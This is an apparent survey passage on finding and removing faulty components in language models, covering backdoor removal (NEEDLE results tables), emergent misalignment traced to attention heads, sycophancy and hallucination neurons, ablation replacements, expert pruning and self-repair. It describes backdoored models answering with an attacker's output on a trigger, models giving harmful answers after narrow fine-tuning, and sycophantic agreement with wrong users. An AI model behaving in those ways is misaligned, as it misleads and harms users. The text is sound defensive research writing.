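If the trigger is known, the defender can measure what it changes inside the model. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) ran language models on prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response. The difference between the two averages is a direction, a fixed pattern across the entries of the stream.

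In a stream with only two entries, the average might be (4, 0) for ordinary prompts and (5, 3) for triggered ones. The difference is (1, 3). Its first entry only makes the ordinary activity stronger, so Kim and colleagues would subtract it, leaving (0, 3). Scaling this to length 1 gives the backdoor direction, (0, 1). In a real model, the direction usually spreads over many entries, so the faulty "part" is a pattern to which many units contribute.

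The NEEDLE method edits the weights of the middle and later layers so that these layers no longer write along the backdoor direction. The table shows averages over six backdoors in two models with about four billion parameters each. A negative loss means general performance improved.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 3 (%) | Attack success, Qwen3 (%) | Performance lost, Gemma 3 (%) | Performance lost, Qwen3 (%) |
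|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3 | 65.4 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to ordinary examples | 29.4 | 29.6 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| CROW, which makes neighbouring layers' activity more alike | 5.0 | 63.3 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components and then fine-tunes | 37.6 | 27.8 | −1.6 | −3.9 |

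The comparison somewhat favours NEEDLE because it uses knowledge of the trigger, and only one of the competing methods does the same. That method, which fine-tunes the network on ordinary examples with the trigger added, still left attack success at over 29 per cent on average.

The main side effect was reduced safety, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In Gemma, removing the direction for a backdoor that made the model insult users raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points with no refusal directions protected, and by about 6 points when Kim and colleagues protected four. Backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove, because protecting refusals also protected part of the backdoor. One of them still succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time in Qwen.

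Sparse autoencoders, like directions, are a way to deal with units that have several functions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea, even if the units behind it have several functions. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used such features to detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A classifier based on the features was about 80 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent for one based on raw activity.

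Better detection did not always lead to a better repair. In the smaller of two Gemma models, retraining a few neurons chosen using these features reduced sycophancy more than retraining neurons chosen from raw activity, but in the larger model it reduced sycophancy less. Training so few neurons also easily goes too far and makes the model lose other abilities.

### Emergent misalignment in five attention heads

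Faults that nobody planted as a backdoor are harder to define. Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the model also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They used 50 pairs of good and bad answers to compute a misalignment direction for each version. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activity in that direction. Of 368 candidate heads, they kept the top five for each version. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

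As a test, the researchers replaced the outputs of the five heads in the misaligned model with those from the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Harmful training data | Before | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

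The answers remained coherent, and the score on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one question. These results are promising, but the test used only nine prompts. The five heads don't contain the whole fault, since 11 to 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned. The method also needs the original model, which the user of a downloaded model may not have.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports even larger effects from single sparse-autoencoder features. Harmful fine-tuning had weakened some features related to safety, and strengthening one of them in a Llama model lowered the share of misaligned answers from 22.92 to 1.67 per cent. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that caused the most misalignment when strengthened failed to restore good behaviour across subjects. This suggests that a feature that can cause a fault may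 not be what causes it in a particular model.

A search based on one example of misalignment may also miss other forms. Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment directions from different datasets were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports nearly unrelated directions for misalignment that arose in another way. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and internal signals did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

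### False statements and sycophancy

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six language models for neurons linked to false answers. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each feedforward neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. Less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons received positive weights. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was 83.6 per cent accurate on questions from the same dataset, compared with 65.2 per cent for one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

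When Gao and colleagues also made these neurons more active, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when users objected, and follow harmful instructions. This suggests that the neurons make the models more compliant in general, and that false answers are one result.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with stricter checks. The classifier again predicted false answers, but its choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of 22 neurons it selected in Gemma 3 4B across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. When two neurons carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to make the classifier keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the data, two selections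 shared, on average, only 45 to 69 per cent of the neurons that appeared in either.

Suppressing nine of the selected neurons did not make the model more truthful. The share of correct answers fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2 per cent, so choosing these particular neurons made a difference of about one percentage point. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether suppression damaged the model's general abilities, and they call this the most important remaining check.

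*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used classifiers to find information about sycophancy in a small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers. A head may carry this information because it helps cause the fault or because it helps prevent it, so a successful search can still point to the wrong repair.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads by how much their output changed when the model judged a false statement, and again when a user pressed it to agree with one. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 in each ranking had 13 heads in common. Silencing these shared heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, so removing them as its suspected cause would have made the fault much worse. Accuracy on factual judgements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the shared heads carry a signal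 that the statement is wrong, and that the model needs this signal to resist the user.

### Shared units and interchangeable units

Ablation can reveal whether a part promotes or opposes a fault, but silencing an attention head removes everything the head does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore distinguishes ablation from patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another run of the model. Patching can show that a head carries the user's opinion. Ablation shows whether the engineer can switch the head off without losing too much accuracy. A head that carries the opinion may be unsuitable for removal because the model also uses it for other tasks.

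Conversely, several parts may share one function. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), three heads involved in sycophancy could compensate for each other, so removing any one may have little effect. Pandey found a similar problem in models with 70 billion parameters. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages no longer showed that the models needed those heads, although other tests still indicated that the heads affected sycophancy. Pandey attributes this to redundancy.

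Ablation can also find parts that other measurements miss. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the head with the most specific effect on sycophancy looked unremarkable on all six measures of its attention pattern and output, and its role became clear only when it was switched off. A search that first shortlists heads by such measures would have missed it.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when faulty units are rare. Suppose 10 of a network's 10,000 units are faulty, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the faulty units and 1 per cent of the healthy ones. It will flag about 10 faulty units and 100 healthy ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged units are faulty.

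The problem grows with the size of the network. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feedforward neurons. If 10 were faulty, the same detector would flag nearly 3,500, and about one in 350 of these would be faulty.

Removing all 110 flagged units would shrink the smaller network by 1.1 per cent. Many networks could tolerate losing that share if the false alarms fell on random units. But a detector that responds to extreme activity or high sensitivity may be especially likely to flag the few parts that the whole network depends on, such as super experts.

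A second test can shorten the list. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will keep about 9.8 of the faulty units and one healthy unit, so 91 per cent of the remaining units are faulty. If both tests use the same examples or measure nearly the same thing, they may make the same mistakes, and the second adds little.

Ablation is a natural second test, and a shortlist makes it practical. The engineer can ablate the 110 shortlisted units one at a time, then in pairs to find units that compensate for each other's removal. The shortlist has 5,995 pairs, compared with almost 50 million in the full network. Testing pairs would still miss larger groups of interchangeable units.

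All this depends on the tester being able to bring out the fault. If the tester doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, the model behaves normally before and after each ablation, whether or not the ablation removed the right unit. Kim and colleagues point to recent methods that try to reconstruct triggers from the model. Wu and Wang showed that, in image classifiers with a fixed set of possible answers, small weight changes can bring out the attacker's answer without the trigger. But a language model can produce any text, so a tester who doesn't know what the attacker wanted may not recognise the output as the fault.

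## Removing the part and choosing what takes its place

Removing a part means deciding which part to take out and what the rest of the network receives in its place. The second decision is easy to overlook, because the network computes something in place of the missing part even if nobody has chosen what. Ali and colleagues point out that published methods for pruning experts usually differ in both decisions, so comparing two methods does not show which decision caused the difference in their results.

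### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

The simplest replacement sets the part's output to zero, which removes its term from the residual stream. But this can be a large change if the output is normally far from zero. Suppose one entry of the output is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. Replacing it with zero changes it by 4 or 6, while replacing it with its mean, 5, always changes it by 1. Resampling uses the entry's value from another, randomly chosen input, so it leaves the entry unchanged half the time and changes it by 2 otherwise.

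The average squared errors are 26 for zero, 1 for the mean and 2 for resampling. In general, the error for an output with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ² + σ² for zero, σ² for the mean and 2σ² for resampling.

A small error can still do a lot of damage, because later layers may react badly to a value they have never received. In the example, 5 never occurs in the intact network, but every resampled value does. For this reason, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says resampling is probably the most principled choice. It also warns that zero is usually outside the normal range of activity, unless the network was trained with layers randomly skipped.

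Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm: deletion, which removes information the part supplied about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about different people, later layers may process the wrong names or receive two conflicting sets of names.

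To reduce spoofing as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction for input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the part's output fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over inputs. Zero, mean and resampled values all carry no information about the current input, so each deletes as much as a* does. Any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

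Li and Janson measured this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median part, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling it and 33.0 per cent as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical part therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

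The choice of replacement affects which parts an engineer keeps. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing even an irrelevant part can push later parts outside their normal range, so a reduced model built with zeros had to keep more parts than one built with mean values. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for the backup heads behind self-repair, the score for ranking heads by ablating them one at a time ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means.

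Zeroing weights is different from zeroing outputs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights with the average of their whole matrix and got results very close to those from zeroing them, because that average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

Replacing a part's output with its mean can preserve the fault an engineer wants to remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampled values delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. Suppose a backdoor unit outputs 0 on clean text and 8 when the trigger appears. Its mean over clean text is 0, and fixing the output at that value disables the unit. But if half of the reference texts contain the trigger, the mean is 4, and the unit now pushes the model towards the attacker's answer on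 every input.

The reference texts should therefore be free of the fault. This is impossible if the fault, such as a constant bias towards one answer, affects every input. In that case the engineer could replace the part's output with zero, despite the side effects, or with the output from a healthy version of the model, as Haseeb and Tahir did with the attention heads of misaligned models.

### Bypassing a layer

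Bypassing a layer replaces everything it adds to the residual stream with zero. The models Lad and colleagues tested usually tolerated this in the middle layers.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) finds that in a small model about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives, regardless of which token the model is about to predict. Bypassing the layer discards this contribution, so replacing the layer with a fitted linear map may work better. Ali and colleagues mention two methods that do this, ReplaceMe and LLM-Streamline.

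Any remaining error passes through the later layers. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, approximate its path as

δ_(l+1) ≈ J_l · δ_l + ε_l,

where δ_l is the error entering layer l, J_l describes how the layer transforms small changes, and ε_l is the new error from any parts missing in that layer. If each of 30 later layers enlarged an error by 5 per cent, it would end up 4.3 times as large. If each shrank it by 5 per cent, about a fifth would remain. The approximation fails when the error is large enough to change which experts the router selects.

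### Four ways to switch off an expert

Experts require a further choice, because the router gives each selected expert a weight. Many routers turn the score z_i of expert i into a probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum covers all the experts in the layer. The layer uses the k experts with the highest probabilities and computes

o = h + Σ g_i · y_i,

where h is the residual stream, y_i is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the raw probability as the weight, g_i = p_i, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than one. IBM's Granite models and Qwen3 divide each probability by the total for the selected experts, so the weights add up to exactly one.

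Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, compared four procedures for disabling the same experts:

- Removal with re-routing excludes the disabled experts before the router computes its probabilities. The next-best experts fill the empty places, and the model applies its own weight rule to the new probabilities.
- Freezing leaves the places empty and keeps the surviving experts' original weights.
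- Renormalising also leaves the places empty, but scales the survivors' weights up until they add to one.
- Raw re-routing fills the places with the next-best experts and gives every selected expert its original probability as its weight.

An example adapted from Ali and colleagues shows how the results differ. A router gives four experts the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and selects the top two. The engineer disables expert 1.

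| Procedure | Weights in a model trained with raw probabilities | Weights in a model trained with normalised weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | Expert 1: 0.40, expert 2: 0.30 | Expert 1: 0.57, expert 2: 0.43 |
| Removal with re-routing | Expert 2: 0.50, expert 3: 0.33 | Expert 2: 0.60, expert 3: 0.40 |
| Freezing | Expert 2: 0.30 | Expert 2: 0.43 |
| Renormalising | Expert 2: 1.00 | Expert 2: 1.00 |
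| Raw re-routing | Expert 2: 0.30, expert 3: 0.20 | Expert 2: 0.30, expert 3: 0.20 |

Renormalising multiplies every survivor's weight by

1 / (m_T − m_D),

where m_T is the total weight of the selected experts before the removal and m_D is the weight of the disabled ones among them. Suppose that the weights add up to 0.4 in a model trained with raw probabilities, and the disabled experts account for 0.1. The factor is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In a model whose weights add up to 1, losing the same share, 0.25, gives a factor of 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

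Most of the factor of 3.3 would remain even if every expert were present, because renormalising would still multiply the weights by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The residual stream h stays the same size, so the experts' contribution becomes far too large relative to it in every layer that has experts.

### The rule used in training

Cheng and colleagues disabled the least active half of the experts in each layer of five models and measured perplexity:

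| Model | Weights in training | Intact | Freezing | Renormalising | Removal with re-routing | Raw re-routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Raw | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Raw | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Normalised | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | Normalised | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-30B | Normalised | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

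In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, freezing and renormalising use the same surviving experts and differ only in how they scale the weights, yet perplexity was 17.21 with one and 258,621.64 with the other. The rise from the intact model's 9.00 to 258,621.64 is equivalent to multiplying perplexity by about 1.48 in each of the 26 layers with experts, so moderate disturbances in each layer can compound into a total collapse.

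The worst procedure depended on the training rule in the way Cheng and colleagues had predicted. Renormalising was worst for both models trained with raw probabilities, because it makes the experts' contribution too large. Raw re-routing was worst for the three models trained with normalised weights, because it makes the contribution too small. In these three, renormalising is part of the model's rule, and it did slightly better or slightly worse than freezing.

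Another of their experiments tested the effect of renormalising the weights without removing any of OLMoE's experts. The router selects eight experts per token in training, and they changed this number. With 16 experts, renormalising raised perplexity from 10.75 to 88.76. With four, it raised perplexity from 15.28 to 27,852, and with two, from 55.66 to 105,420. Fewer experts have a smaller total probability, so renormalising multiplies their weights by a larger factor.

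It is therefore safest to keep the remaining experts' contribution close to the scale the later layers received in training. But applying the training formula does not always achieve this. In a model trained with raw probabilities, removal with re-routing multiplies each remaining expert's weight by 1/(1 − P), where P is the disabled experts' share of the total probability. If P is one half, every remaining weight doubles. Cheng and colleagues count this procedure as following the training formula, while Ali and colleagues count it as a departure.

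The evidence mostly supports Ali and colleagues. On their nine multiple-choice tests, removal with re-routing scored 0.8 to 8.5 points lower than raw re-routing on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Cheng and colleagues' results, removal with re-routing also gave higher perplexity than raw re-routing on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The exception is OLMoE with half its experts disabled, where every procedure raised perplexity more than twentyfold.

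The choice of experts to disable also matters. When Cheng and colleagues froze the weights in the larger Granite model, disabling the least active half of the experts gave a perplexity of 112.63, while disabling a random half gave between 11,428 and 93,759 across three random selections.

A suitable procedure prevents the worst damage but may still leave the model useless for the task. With frozen weights, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 83.1 to 78.7 per cent. But its MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 25.0 per cent, the level of guessing, and its GSM8K score fell from 66.2 to 0.4 per cent.

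### What can stand in for a missing expert

Re-routing gives the missing expert's work to other experts. The engineer can also leave the router as it was and put something cheaper in the expert's place. Ali and colleagues removed the same experts each time and varied only the replacement. One was a constant, the expert's average output over the tokens it used to handle. Another was a fitted linear map,

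N(x) = μ + U · V(x − x̄),

where x is the input, x̄ is the average input and μ is the average output. The matrix V reduces the input to 32 numbers, and U turns these into an output of full length. The map also limits extreme values. Without the second term, it is the same as the constant.

For re-routing, they compared the scale used in training with the alternative. The training scale uses raw probabilities for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and weights normalised over the newly selected experts for Moonlight and Granite. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the nine tests with half the experts removed. Guessing scores about 40.5%.

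| Model | Intact | Constant | Fitted map | Re-routing, trained scale | Re-routing, other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 56.5 |
| Moonlight | 71.5 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 58.4 |
| Granite-3.0-3B | 61.8 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 44.7 |

No replacement was best in every case, and some of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. But re-routing at the wrong scale did worse than the constant in all four models. Sending the missing expert's tokens to one particular remaining expert, with the missing expert's weight, scored 1.2 to 6.1 points below re-routing at the trained scale.

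The fitted map helps even though it copies the expert poorly. In the three OLMoE layers that Ali and colleagues checked, its error was only 8.5 to 30.4 per cent lower than the constant's. The map also needs enough sample text to help reliably. In OLMoE, it improved on the constant by about 3.5 points when fitted on 1,000 sequences, whichever sample they used. When it was fitted on 100 sequences, the gain was 3.2 points with one sample and 0.7 with another.

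The replacements also differ in speed. With half of OLMoE's experts removed, the constant cut the time to process a batch of 32 prompts by about 25 per cent, the fitted map by 16 per cent and re-routing by 2 per cent. Re-routing still runs eight full experts for every token, so it saves memory but little computation.

The earlier results with constants showed that multiple-choice scores can change little while arithmetic and programming scores fall sharply. Replacements can also score alike on multiple choice but differ on other tasks. With a quarter of Moonlight's experts removed, the constant, the fitted map and re-routing scored 68.7, 68.8 and 68.7 per cent on multiple choice. On GSM8K they scored 32.6, 32.8 and 42.8 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for the intact model.

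When constants replaced the removed experts, Moonlight wrote code with syntax errors. With re-routing, its syntax was correct, but it called functions that don't exist. None of the replacements preserved programming ability when Ali and colleagues used general text to choose which experts to remove.

The replacement mattered most when the researchers used school mathematics problems to choose which of OLMoE's experts to remove. Re-routing preserved nearly all of the model's GSM8K score. With the same half of the experts removed, the model scored 41.0 per cent with fitted maps but only 21.6 per cent with constants, less than half the intact model's score. An engineer who tried only constants would have wrongly concluded that those experts held about half of the model's arithmetic ability.

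### Repair by brief retraining

Brief retraining, which some researchers call healing, lets the remaining parts adapt to the removal. Hyeon and Do removed or merged between a quarter and half of the experts in two models with 26 and 30 billion parameters. They then trained each resulting model once on 3,000 pieces of ordinary web text, using two GPUs. Adjusting all the weights recovered an average of 37.3 per cent of the lost performance across 28 tests. At that rate, a model that had fallen from 70 to 50 points would regain about 7.5.

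Adjusting only the router was much less effective. Router training can correct the weights given to the surviving experts, but it can't change what those experts compute. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3 selected the same experts as the original model in only 8 per cent of the cases that Hyeon and Do examined. In nearly all the other cases, at least one expert that the original had selected was missing, and reweighting the remaining experts could not generally make up for the loss.

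Retraining can also take little compute in networks without experts. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) pruned Qwen2.5-7B by 50 per cent, which raised its perplexity to 920.56. Two minutes of training on one GPU lowered it to 24.27. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the existing weights unchanged. Using the intact model as a teacher brought no consistent benefit here or in Hyeon and Do's experiments, so the engineer can often leave out the teacher and save the memory it would need.

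Retraining can largely make up for a poor choice of parts when few enough are removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that without a quarter of their layers, models retrained after random removal did about as well as models whose removed layers had been chosen carefully. Without half their layers, models kept 42.2 per cent of their performance if the layers were chosen by measured accuracy, 31.2 per cent if they were chosen by how little each one changed its input, and 20.5 per cent if they were chosen at random.

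*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) tests removing a quarter of the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and then retraining only the attention modules. The model kept 95.4 per cent of its performance when the removed experts were chosen at random, and 98.9 per cent with the best selection.

Larger removals can still leave a useful model if its task is narrow. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removed 87.5 per cent of GPT-OSS's experts. The pruned model failed on every input, but training it on translations from the original model made it a reasonable translator. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) instead adjusts the remaining experts so that each layer's output stays close to the original. A version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters lost three quarters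 of its experts this way and kept 97 per cent of its score on a mathematics test.

Some damage has simpler remedies than changing the weights. If a pruned model gets stuck in a loop, the operator can stop the answer and generate another one. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) therefore argues that a repair that changes the weights has to beat these remedies, not just the broken model. It tests a penalty on certain tokens first, then retrying, then an edit without training, and only then retraining.

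Engineers also need to check that they are testing the repaired model. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes two cases in which an evaluation silently used the unrepaired model. In one, a later step pruned the saved file again. In the other, rounding erased the small updates. The scores before and after the repair matched to many decimal places, which revealed the mistakes.

### Masking or deleting

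Masking switches a part off but leaves its weights in the file, while permanent deletion removes them. Masking suits a chip failure because the operator can remove the mask when the chip is back in service. It also suits provisionally removing a suspected learned fault, since the engineer can undo a mistake. But masking saves no memory, and anyone who has the file can switch the part back on.

Deletion prevents this and makes the model smaller. Removing half of OLMoE's experts reduced its weights from 13.8 to 7.4 gigabytes. The engineer may still have to keep the router's weights for each deleted expert, because raw re-routing uses the original probabilities and the router can't compute them without those weights. If they are missing from the file, a model trained with raw probabilities has to use the wrong scale. In OLMoE, they amount to about 2,000 numbers per expert, compared with about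 6.3 million for the expert itself.

Retraining makes even a mask hard to reverse, because the remaining parts adapt to the gap and switching the masked part back on no longer restores the original model. Retraining may also bring back the fault. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* stores its trained corrections as separate adapters that the operator adds when loading the model. The operator can return to the pruned model by leaving out the adapters, but restoring a deleted expert still requires a copy of the original weights.

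## Checking that the fault is gone

The redundancy that lets a network keep working after a part is removed can also preserve the fault. Suppose an engineer removes an attention head that carries a backdoor, and the test prompts no longer trigger it. Another head may have taken over part of that head's function, too weakly to produce the attacker's answer on those prompts but strongly enough on others. The remaining weights may also retain enough of the backdoor that a little more training would restore it. A single test right after the removal would miss both problems.

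### How self-repair works

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits depend on the sum of all the modules' outputs, so each module contributes its own share to a token's logit. This share is the module's direct effect. If no later part reacted to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect of the ablated module. Self-repair is the difference between the actual and the expected change:

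self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated part's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* describes how later layers of a network can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one. The experiments replaced the output of one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. When an attention layer was lost, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the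 network, these responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied widely between heads and tokens. Sometimes later parts of the model overcorrected, so ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

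Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, S. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream reduces this size to S′, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that is left. The logit then changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

For example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss, although no other module has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

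### Self-repair in larger models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the compensating parts already oppose the ablated part in the intact model, and that the ablation only removes the signal they oppose. They studied how four chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

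Ahmad and colleagues varied the activity of these core neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activity, at −1 it has the activity it would show for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of most of the later parts they tested followed a straight line,

E(λ) = b + γ · λ,

where b is the part's contribution when the core signal is neutral and γ is its response to that signal. Suppose that b is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the part contributes −2, so it works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes +1 and seems to have stepped in to help, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

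Of the 81 parts, 52 had a reliably negative γ, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Another 16 reinforced the core signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. But the researchers chose the parts for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the network.

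Setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove its signal. If a core neuron's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, λ = 0 on this scale corresponds to an activity of 4. Zero activity corresponds to λ = −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the neuron normally sends.

Parts of an intact network also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, layers tended to reverse part of the preceding layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would be a complete reversal. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. The next layer therefore opposes a weakened layer less, which looks like repair. This can't be the only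 cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern.

Larger models may repair less of the damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used two-name sentences like those in Li and Janson's test, which the model has to complete with the name of the person receiving something. Some heads, called retrieval heads, raise the logit of the right name. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When retrieval heads are missing, the suppression heads have less to act on and subtract less. Gupta and colleagues divide the result into

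H = D − R − B − N,

where H is the loss at the output, D is the contribution of the removed heads, R is the relief from suppression, B is the net response of all other modules and N is the effect of the final rescaling.

Removing enough retrieval heads from Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution had different effects depending on model size. The 410-million-parameter model compensated fully, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that suppression heads normally subtracted 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression to relax.

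In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues prevented the repair by holding the responding heads' outputs at the values they had in the intact model. The table gives the results in logits.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads fixed | Loss with backup and suppression heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
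| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The largest model still had useful backups, since holding them fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But the helpful response was spread over many heads. Covering 90 per cent of it took 34 heads in the model with 12 billion parameters, compared with one in the model with 1 billion. Finding all the backups is therefore harder in the larger model, even though they hide less of the damage.

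These results come from one simple task. Pandey's work on sycophancy suggests that redundancy can still hide the role of heads in models with 70 billion parameters. Engineers should therefore measure self-repair for the specific fault in the model they are repairing, because a result from a smaller model may not carry over.

### Why single ablations mislead

Suppose two parts, A and B, contribute to a test score. In one network, each is a full backup for the other. In another, they work at the same time but their contributions overlap.

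| Parts removed | Points lost with backups | Points lost with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 30 |
| A and B | 40 | 40 |

In the network with backups, neither part seems to matter when ablated alone, but removing both loses 40 points. In the network with overlap, the two single losses add up to 60 points, 20 more than the joint loss. The interaction between the parts is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses. It is +40 with backups and −20 with overlap, and ablating the parts one at a time cannot reveal it.

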